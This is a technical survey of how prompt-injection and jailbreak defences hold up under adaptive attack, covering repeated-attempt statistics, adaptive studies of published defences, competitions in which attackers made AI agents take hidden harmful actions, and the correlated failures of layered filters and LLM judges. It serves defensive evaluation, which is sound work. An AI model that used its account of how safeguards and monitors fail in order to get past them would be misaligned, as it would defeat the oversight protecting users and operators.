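Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. It is too high when some targets are much harder than others. Suppose a tester uses 100 scenarios, of which 98 resist every attempt and two fail half the time. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has succeeded in only 2% of them. The estimate is too low when the attacker learns from earlier attempts, because later ones are then more likely to succeed.

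The system card (a safety report released with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 includes figures that allow a comparison. Anthropic tested models working as coding assistants against Shade, an automated attacker that adapts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives further figures from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from existing attacks that had worked on several models. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

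| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.7% | 200 | 17.5% | 75% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | 29.9% | 200 | 87.5% | 100% |

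Every measured figure is lower than predicted, so the differences between targets seem to have had more effect than whatever the attacker learned. Repeated attempts still raised the success rate from 0.7% to 17.5%. Testers could not have accurately estimated that increase from the single-attempt rate or the formula, so they need to measure success at several different numbers of attempts.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

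The best-known adaptive evaluation is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a group of 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They attacked twelve published defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) change the wording or layout of the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
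- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) label text as safe or unsafe.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly protect against jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content that the model's developer forbids. The other ten defences address prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested the defences using gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human attackers, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work against each one.

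Nasr and colleagues achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original studies had mostly reported rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistants that use tools such as email and travel booking, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time while also making the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. Their attacks on StruQ and Circuit Breakers always succeeded.

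The AgentDojo results also depend heavily on the model. The table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with the automated search, which could make up to 800 queries in each scenario. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed |
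|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that the model was already secure and that all seven defences were equally good. But the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence.

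The headline result also needs qualifying, because no combination with GPT-5 Mini reached 90%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have raised the rates, but did not test this. Some of the differences between defences could be due to chance, because the search ran only once per scenario and its results varied a lot from run to run.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the assistant's actions as it responded to their attacks. Together they beat every challenge, including 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that the automated search also attacked. The search succeeded in 69% of those. However, this compares one run of the search with everyone who tried, and a scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75%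 and the other two did worse than the search. The result is good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that automated tools miss, but not that a typical person is better than the search.

### Whether adding filters helps

Nasr and colleagues conclude that adding more filters does not solve the underlying problem, and write that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails. Their detailed results support a narrower conclusion, because they attacked most defences one at a time and give no separate success rate for two or more detectors used in sequence.

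The closest evidence comes from adding a filter to MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist attacks. The search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign alone. Adding PromptGuard or Protect AI barely lowered that rate, to 95% and 94% respectively, while Model Armor lowered it to 82% and PIGuard to 64%. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73% to 38%.

Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attackers' computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could fail rather than how many resources an attack would need. Many real attackers would lack this advantage, but it matters less than it might seem, because successful searches took a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

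Information was probably a greater advantage. After each attempt against a filter, the search received the filter's verdict and confidence score. A customer attacking the shop's assistant would see a refusal at most, and someone who hid an attack in a product review might see nothing. Attackers can get these scores by running their own copy of a classifier, but only if it is publicly available.

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, all of which depend in some way on a model's behaviour. They left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is strong evidence against relying on defences that depend on a model's behaviour to stop a determined attacker, but it does not show how much several different defences can achieve together. Nasr and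 colleagues regard detectors as useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

### A learning attacker against prompt-based defences

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker that keeps going for much longer. They put three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attacks per round. Both attacker and target used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off. They tested nine configurations: no defence, five individual defences meant to stop the model from leaking the secrets, an output filter, all the defences combined, and the combination without the output filter.

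After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked fairly good. The "sandwich" defence, which puts security rules at both ends of the prompt, had leaked only a fragment of its instructions. When Deep and colleagues extended the test, all five individual defences failed badly, with leak scores of at least 0.9 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.3:

| Defence | Round of severe leak |
|---|---|
| Input filtering by phrase patterns and an LLM judge | 39 |
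| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority of system instructions over user text | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |

The failures were sudden, with severe leaks coming after hundreds or thousands of mostly fruitless attacks. A tester who stopped after 25 rounds and applied the retry formula would have seen no severe leaks from which to estimate p. Deep and colleagues advise against trusting tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds, but two of the five defences lasted well beyond that.

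The output filter, which blocks any response containing text from the system prompt, had no recorded leaks. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in total, although the six runs of 5,000 that they describe would make 30,000. The result is weaker evidence than it seems because the scoring method also looked for exact text from the system prompt, so the filter blocked almost exactly what the test counted as a leak. Both could have missed paraphrased instructions or an encoded secret, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge.

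Their most useful evidence on layering comes from the combination without the output filter. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored only 0.10, whereas each individual defence eventually allowed a leak scoring at least 0.9. Combining several individually weak defences therefore limited the damage, at least in this one run.

Six of the seven authors have addresses at Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. The study recommends restricting sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until "tools like Swept AI" have verified their defences. Its finding that short tests are misleading therefore favours the company's business, but Nasr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion independently.

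### How much the gap depends on the attacker

Other researchers have found smaller gaps between static and adaptive tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on the small open model Qwen3-4B, the best static attack had an average success rate of 21.7% across several defences, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. With a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. SecurityWeek reports that in Google DeepMind's tests of defences for Gemini 2.0, adaptation raised the attack success rate in 16 of 24 cases.

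Access to the target also matters. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran automated attacks with modest computing budgets. (Tramèr also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*.) Their best method for attacking a single known task succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B but only about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Attacks optimised on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, so an attacker would have needed to optimise attacks on GPT-5 itself.

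People attacking in large numbers did better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, they had to make an AI agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. The rules favoured participants, who could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

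By mid-2026, some newer models had almost perfect scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's system card gives an attack success rate of 3.7% for the model without additional safeguards, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore seem to account for part of the perfect score.

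A model that resists every attack from weaker attackers can still fail against a stronger one. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 100 scenarios in which attackers could make up to 150 queries. Argon resisted in every scenario when the attackers used any of three weaker Gemini models, but in only 87% when they used Argon itself. When those attackers could make up to 320 queries, Argon resisted in 66%. It would have resisted in about 74% if the attackers' chance of success per query had stayed constant, so in this test they seem to have become more effective as they went on. With only 100 scenarios, though, part of the difference could be chance.

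The attackers' goals in this test were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might be more suspicious of a request to transfer money. The researchers also turned off Google's defences outside the model, so the results don't show how often an attack would succeed against the finished product.

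Some defences have held up in adaptive tests, but the tests were limited. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each of an assistant's actions against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, the assistant completed fewer of its tasks while under attack, 27% rather than 45%. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten attack template and a small model, and they suggest that the attack may have been too weak. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle.

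Developers of new defences often design the adaptive test themselves. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents, and tests it against an attack written with full knowledge of the filter. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one dataset and 23.2% on another. Such a test is more informative than published attacks alone, but it covers only one way of defeating the filter. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers also make it easy for outsiders to try to break their defences.

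### Whether raising the attacker's cost counts as security

Defences that depend on a model keep failing under enough pressure, so researchers disagree about what such defences achieve. Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that no model is immune and says it aims to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* adds that layered defences force attackers to use methods that need more resources or are easier to detect.

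Nasr and colleagues apply a higher standard, based on the traditional assumption in security research that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. A defence can still rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. A defence that a cluster of processors could break in a day does not meet their standard. Narisetty and colleagues similarly argue that a defence whose chance of failure keeps rising with repeated attempts reduces the number of incidents but does not cap it.

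Both views can be right about different attacks. Suppose each attempt on the shop's assistant costs an attacker $0.10 and a fraudulent refund is worth $30. If 1% of attempts succeed, each refund costs the attacker $10 on average, so the fraud is profitable. If a better filter lowers the success rate to 0.1%, the average cost rises to $100 and the fraud loses money. But if one success would expose a customer database worth $100,000 to the attacker, the same filter makes almost no difference to whether the attack is worthwhile.

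Per-attempt figures can show that a defence makes attacks harder even when it doesn't stop them. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. Participants still beat the challenge, but they needed about 250 submissions per success instead of nine. Other defences did less well, and in several cases submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it.

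Safeguards that make a single attack less likely to succeed do not always protect better against repeated attempts. In Anthropic's tests of models operating a computer, safeguards reduced the success rate of single attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 28.4% to 18.9%. After 200 attempts, though, the attacker had succeeded in 92.9% of scenarios with the safeguards and 85.7% without them. These two percentages are consistent with a test of only 14 scenarios, in which case they differ by one scenario. With Opus 4.5, by contrast, the safeguards roughly halved the success rate at both one attempt and 200.

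The effort needed to attack a system can also fall after a defence is in place. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker who finds such an attack can reuse it against many targets instead of finding a new one for each. The results of Kurakin and colleagues suggest that better attacking models reduce the effort further. A developer who relies on attacks taking a lot of effort therefore has to keep measuring that effort.

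A deterministic limit, such as the shop's cap on refunds, avoids this problem for whatever it covers, because repeated attempts can't get past it if the program enforces it correctly. The developers may be able to do no more about lies that code can't check than make fraud harder and more expensive.

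## When a second layer adds protection

An attacker who can eventually get past any one filter may still find it hard to get past two at once. The argument for adding a second layer has three premises:

- Each layer stops some attacks that would otherwise succeed.
- The layers miss different attacks, so that one catches some of what the other lets through.
- The layers together refuse few enough legitimate requests for the application to stay useful.

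A second layer may add little or no protection if it blocks only attacks that the model would have resisted anyway, or if it has the same weakness as the first. False refusals may also add up until customers give up. In the Gandalf trial, most of the replayed attacks triggered at least one defence but only 14.5% triggered all three, which gives some support to the idea that layers miss different attacks.

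### The joint miss rate

Suppose the shop checks every message with a guard classifier and an LLM judge, and blocks it if either objects. An attack gets through only if both miss it. The share of attacks that do so is the joint miss rate:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of attacks that the classifier misses on its own, p₂ is the share that the judge misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. To calculate ρ, the shop's testers would score each attack 1 for a layer that missed it and 0 for a layer that caught it, then correlate the two columns of scores. The correlation is positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks, zero if their misses are unrelated, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The square root is the product of the two columns' standard deviations, and multiplying the correlation by it gives a share of attacks.

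Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that multiplying the two miss rates assumes ρ is zero. The table shows how much this assumption matters when each layer misses 10% of attacks.

| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate | Share of the classifier's misses that the judge catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
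| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Correlation reduces the gain from the second layer without removing it. Adding the judge lowers the miss rate by p₁ − P, which is positive whenever the judge catches anything the classifier misses. Even with ρ = 0.6, the judge catches more than a third of the attacks that the classifier misses, although the joint miss rate is over six times the product of the two layers' miss rates.

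The same correlation can mean different things for different pairs of layers. If one layer misses 5% of attacks and the other misses 50%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.23, and at that value the weaker layer adds no protection because it misses everything that the stronger one misses. With two equally good layers, most of the benefit of adding the second would remain at the same correlation.

The formula also assumes that both layers examine every message. To save money, a developer may let a cheap classifier decide the cases it is confident about and send only the rest to an expensive one. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on jailbreaks. When the attacks resembled the training data, the two kinds of classifier shared only 23% of their errors, so they seemed to complement each other. But when the attacks came from unfamiliar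 sources, the cheap classifier labelled 72% of them harmless with high confidence, so they never reached the expensive one.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint misses on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including commands that would delete data or expose passwords. Of these, 560 were labelled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow, and 180 as actions that deserved only a warning. Yang left the warning group out of the calculations.

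One layer was a set of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text without using a model. The other four were LLM judges: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every layer judged every action, so Yang could see exactly which misses coincided. The table compares two pairs of layers on the 560 actions that should be blocked.

| Pair | Missed alone | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses | ρ |
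|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) | −0.02 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) | 0.43 |

Opus alone missed 59 actions. Adding Haiku caught 30 of them, while adding the rules caught 52, even though the rules missed more actions than Haiku when each was used alone. A developer who added Haiku to Opus because it was the more accurate of the two would have been left with 29 misses instead of 7.

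To compare such pairs, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the pair's typical miss rate, that would produce the measured result. The typical rate is the geometric mean, g = √(p₁p₂). If n independent layers each miss a share g of attacks, they jointly miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the measured rate P and solving for n gives

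n = ln P / ln g.

For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and P is 0.0125, so n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119, or about 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.1054 and P is 0.0518, so n is about 1.32. The rules and Opus therefore did about as well as two independent layers, while the two judges, Haiku and Opus, did about as well as 1.3.

The lowest possible value of n is 1 when the two layers have the same miss rate, and it rises as the difference between their miss rates grows. For the rules and Opus, this minimum is 1.06. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of the actions. Pairing this list with a judge would give an n of at least 1.83 even if the list caught nothing that the judge missed, so n is not very informative when the layers are very unequal.

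The same pattern appeared in every pair. When Yang counted a request for human review as a catch, pairs of judges were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, and the rules paired with any one judge were worth between 1.80 and 2.13. The results also held when Yang collected the judgements again with fixed model versions. The first time, Anthropic's service had answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8.

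This is good evidence that a second LLM judge adds less protection than you would expect from multiplying the two judges' miss rates. The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is weaker. Yang chose a test for independence before collecting most of the final verdicts, and no pairing of rules with a judge passed it. The rules and Opus had only seven joint misses, so the data are compatible with a moderate positive or negative association between their failures.

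The choice of actions also favoured the rules. Yang had built the system that contains the rules, tuned them on one of the three collections of actions, and patched them after finding failures in another. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those two collections but 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud services and other areas they do not target. Independence is of limited value without accuracy, because a layer that misses 53% of dangerous actions independently of its partner still lets through about half of those its partner misses.

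On another research team's collection, every layer missed most of the 558 risky pieces of code. Yang scored pairs of layers on a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence. Rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19 when Yang counted requests for human review as misses. Rules still complemented a judge better than a second judge did, but by a smaller margin than before.

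Nobody in the study adapted the actions to get past the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that no rule matches it. The rules miss every such attack, so p₁ is 1 and the formula reduces to P = p₂, the judge's own miss rate. The rules would then add no protection, even if their misses had been uncorrelated with the judge's in testing.

### What each layer adds

A developer choosing a layer usually sees how accurate it is on its own. To test whether this accuracy predicts what the layer adds to a stack, Yang formed every possible group of three judges and added another layer to each. The last column below counts the actions that a group missed and the new layer caught, added up over the four groups, so the same action can count more than once. These figures treat a request for human review as a miss.

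| Added layer | Missed alone | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth judge (average of the four) | 13.3% | 22 |
| The rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The rules with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| The list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and a typical judge were almost equally accurate alone, but the rules added about four times as much protection. The extra cloud rules lowered the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the stack. In the collection where the cloud rules had most of their effect, all four judges already caught every action that those rules newly caught. The pattern list was a very poor filter, yet it caught a few actions that the judges missed.

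Accuracy alone is misleading because it counts every catch equally, while a new layer helps only with the attacks that the existing layers miss. Developers therefore need to test an improvement within the whole stack, as Yang's result shows. Yang tested only one package of extra rules, so the result does not show that improving a rule set is usually pointless.

The results also depended on how Yang counted actions that a judge sent to a human for review, rather than allowing them, issuing a warning or blocking them. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review, while the other judges sent between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 was by far the most accurate judge if review counts as a catch, missing only 1.4% of the actions, but it missed 9.8% and was not much better than the others if review counts as a miss.

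Counting review as a catch changed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in GPT-5.5's favour. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that all three Anthropic judges had missed, but 8 of those counted only because it had sent them for review. The comparison between the rules plus Opus and the two judges hardly changed, at 2.09 layers against 1.32 when review counted as a miss.

Which way of counting is right depends on the application. An escalation stops the attack if the shop's staff check the refund before any money moves and make the right decision, but not if the refund goes ahead unchecked. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so reported the results both ways.

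### Why separately built layers fail together

Two layers can miss the same attacks even if their developers never communicated and shared no code. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that this can happen simply because some inputs are harder than others. They studied critical software, such as flight control, in which several teams independently write versions of the same program and the system follows the majority result.

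Their model starts with θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on the input x. If two teams work independently, the probability that both versions fail on x is θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of this over all inputs. Writing E for the average and Var for the variance,

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the product of the two average failure rates. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs. Since a variance can't be negative, the probability that two such versions fail together is at least the product, and equals it only if every input is equally hard.

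The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose 90% of the attacks on the shop are crude and the other 10% are plausible lies. Two separately built filters each miss 2% of the crude attacks and 60% of the plausible lies. Each filter then misses 7.8% of all attacks, so multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 0.61%. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6², or about 3.6%, six times the prediction. The correlation between their misses is 0.42, almost the same as Yang measured for Haiku and Opus, even though the filters have nothing in common except the attacks they face.

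Eckhardt and Lee worked through a similar case with an invented but plausible spread of difficulty, in which a single version failed on 2 in 10,000 inputs. Taking the majority result of five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than a hundred thousandfold. A developer would need 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

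In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the failure probabilities under two methods, the probability that both versions fail is

E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance has replaced the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose the shop replaces one of its filters with a set of rules that misses 8% of the crude attacks but only 6% of the plausible lies, perhaps because the rules check order records instead of judging the wording. Like the filter they replace, the rules miss 7.8% of attacks overall. The joint miss rate is now 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.06, or about 0.5%, slightly below the 0.61% obtained by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

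*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, describes two ways to seek such differences. Managers can let teams choose their own methods and tools and hope they make different mistakes, or they can force diversity by requiring different methods and tools. Combining pattern rules with an LLM judge is closer to forced diversity, while buying a second judge from another company relies more on hoping it makes different mistakes.

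That hope has little support so far. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and pairing it with any of the other four judges was worth between 1.26 and 1.34 layers when review counted as a miss, about the same as a pair of Anthropic judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that accurate models agree in their errors more than less accurate ones do. Two models from different companies with no publicly known connection agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. The study used general test questions rather than attacks, but it suggests that upgrading both judges could make each more accurate and their errors more alike.

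Adding many judges runs into a limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models label the same 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that k equally correlated votes are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄), where ρ̄ is the average correlation.

The nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. These figures measure the information in a vote, so they aren't comparable with Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item.

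Trained detectors of prompt attacks show a similar but less complete overlap. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) compared several detectors on 450 examples and found that their errors were concentrated in the same hard category of disguised attacks, but each detector also had its own weaknesses.

Nobody knows how much LLM judges' misses overlap because some actions are hard to judge, and how much because the models work in similar ways. Yang estimated each action's difficulty from how many of the other layers missed it, and attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on which layers were included and how review was counted. The rest could come from a weakness the models share or from an imperfect measure of difficulty.

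### Seven safeguards attacked separately and together

Yang's actions stayed the same whichever layer was judging them. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead used attackers that adapted to each defence, which makes it less clear what a correlation between two layers means. They distinguish three questions:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past both safeguards, using a different prompt for each?
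- Do both safeguards miss the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the whole stack?

The joint miss formula applies only when both layers face the same prompt. Beating each layer with a different prompt doesn't show whether any single prompt can beat both. Neither result shows what an attacker could do by optimising against the complete stack.

The study used 100 harmful requests and two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. The seven safeguards were two filters for statistically unusual text, two probes that read the model's internal activity, a guard classifier, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that answers several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for Vicuna, which was easier to attack.

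Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran the same automated attack three times with no safeguard, then attacked each safeguard separately. The runs without a safeguard succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. The correlations between safeguards, excluding the guard classifier, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline average, which is less than the 0.094 by which the baseline varied between pairs of runs.

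In the baseline test, repeating the attack on an unprotected model produced about as much agreement as a correlation of 0.65 between two safeguards, so that correlation does not by itself show that the safeguards share a weakness. Much of the agreement arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this, the average correlation between the safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

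They next gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. One text filter and one probe blocked none of them, so their results had a correlation of 1, but only because neither had any effect. The other text filter blocked 7 prompts, the other probe blocked 30, and the guard classifier blocked 786. Four of the seven safeguards therefore did almost nothing against this attack, although the filter that blocked none had blocked every prompt in a test of an older kind of attack.

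A layer can block many prompts yet stop few attacks that would otherwise succeed. On Llama-2, which refuses harmful requests more readily, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but barely changed how many attacks succeeded, because the model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway.

The automated attack succeeded in 74% of attempts against the unprotected model and 3% with the guard classifier in place. A second attack, which used another language model to rewrite the requests, had a 19% success rate with the classifier in place, even though it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts.

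The second attack succeeded 22% of the time against the undefended model, so the classifier appears to have lowered its success rate by only about three percentage points. This may understate the classifier's effect, because Alotaibi and Ahmed started their searches against defended models from the prompts they had found against the undefended model and then searched further. Still, a developer who had tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the classifier's protection.

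Finally, they attacked whole stacks. The table compares the success rate of these attacks with a prediction made by counting the requests on which every layer in the stack had failed when attacked separately.

| Stack | Measured success | Predicted success | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard classifier | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
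| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| One probe and the refusal prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| One text filter and the altered copies | 66% | 59% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. Six layers together lowered the attack success rate to 57%, from 65% for the best of them alone, but this was less than half the predicted improvement. With all seven layers, the classifier provided nearly all the protection, and too few attacks succeeded to show whether the other six added anything.

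Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the predictions were too optimistic because the layers affect one another. Randomness in the attacks could also explain much of the gap. If two attacks on an unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, then by the joint miss formula both succeed on about 67%. The predicted attack success rate against two safeguards that do nothing would therefore be 67%, but the actual rate would be 74%. This is close to the result for the two probes. Either way, attacking layers separately and counting their shared failures makes a stack look safer than it is.

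The study covers single-message jailbreaks, and both models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to a current application that reads documents and uses tools. Stronger models are also harder to study this way. The automated attack succeeded against the unprotected Llama-2 on only about 15% of requests, and the baseline correlation then varied too much between runs for Alotaibi and Ahmed to use it to compare the safeguards.

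### How false refusals add up

Suppose the shop blocks a message whenever either of two layers flags it, and the first layer wrongly flags 3% of legitimate messages while the second wrongly flags 4%. Together they block 4% of legitimate messages if the second layer flags every legitimate message that the first does, about 6.9% if their errors are independent, and 7% if they never flag the same legitimate message.

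The ideal pair of layers would therefore miss different attacks but wrongly refuse the same legitimate requests. Layers that work differently, however, are likely to differ in both respects. In part of Yang's data, the rules wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and none of the four main judges flagged more than one of those 17. A developer who added the rules to a judge would gain most of the rules' correct detections, but also nearly all of their false alarms.

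These rates can change even when nobody deliberately changes the stack. In one of Yang's runs, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with 6 in an earlier run that Yang recorded as using the same version. Yang presented the actions to the model differently in the two runs.

Blocking a message only when most layers flag it can reduce false refusals. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for web-browsing agents, notes that this majority vote produces fewer false alarms than blocking when any layer flags the message, but also catches fewer attacks. The difference can be large when attacks are hard to detect. If each of three filters independently misses 60% of the plausible lies sent to the shop, blocking on any flag lets through 0.6³, or about 22% of them, while a majority vote lets through about 65%, more than a single filter would.

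The benefit of voting also depends on independence. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) derives a limit on the false alarms of AEGIS, a defence in which detectors at different depths of a model vote on each input. With L detectors that each have a false alarm rate of at most β, and a rule that blocks an input once Γ of them object, the standard limit is

exp(−2L(Γ/L − β)²).

With 20 detectors, a false alarm rate of 5% each and a threshold of 10 votes, this gives about 0.03%. But the derivation assumes that the detectors make mistakes roughly independently, which is doubtful when they all read the same model. If they all made the same mistakes, the combined false alarm rate would be 5%.

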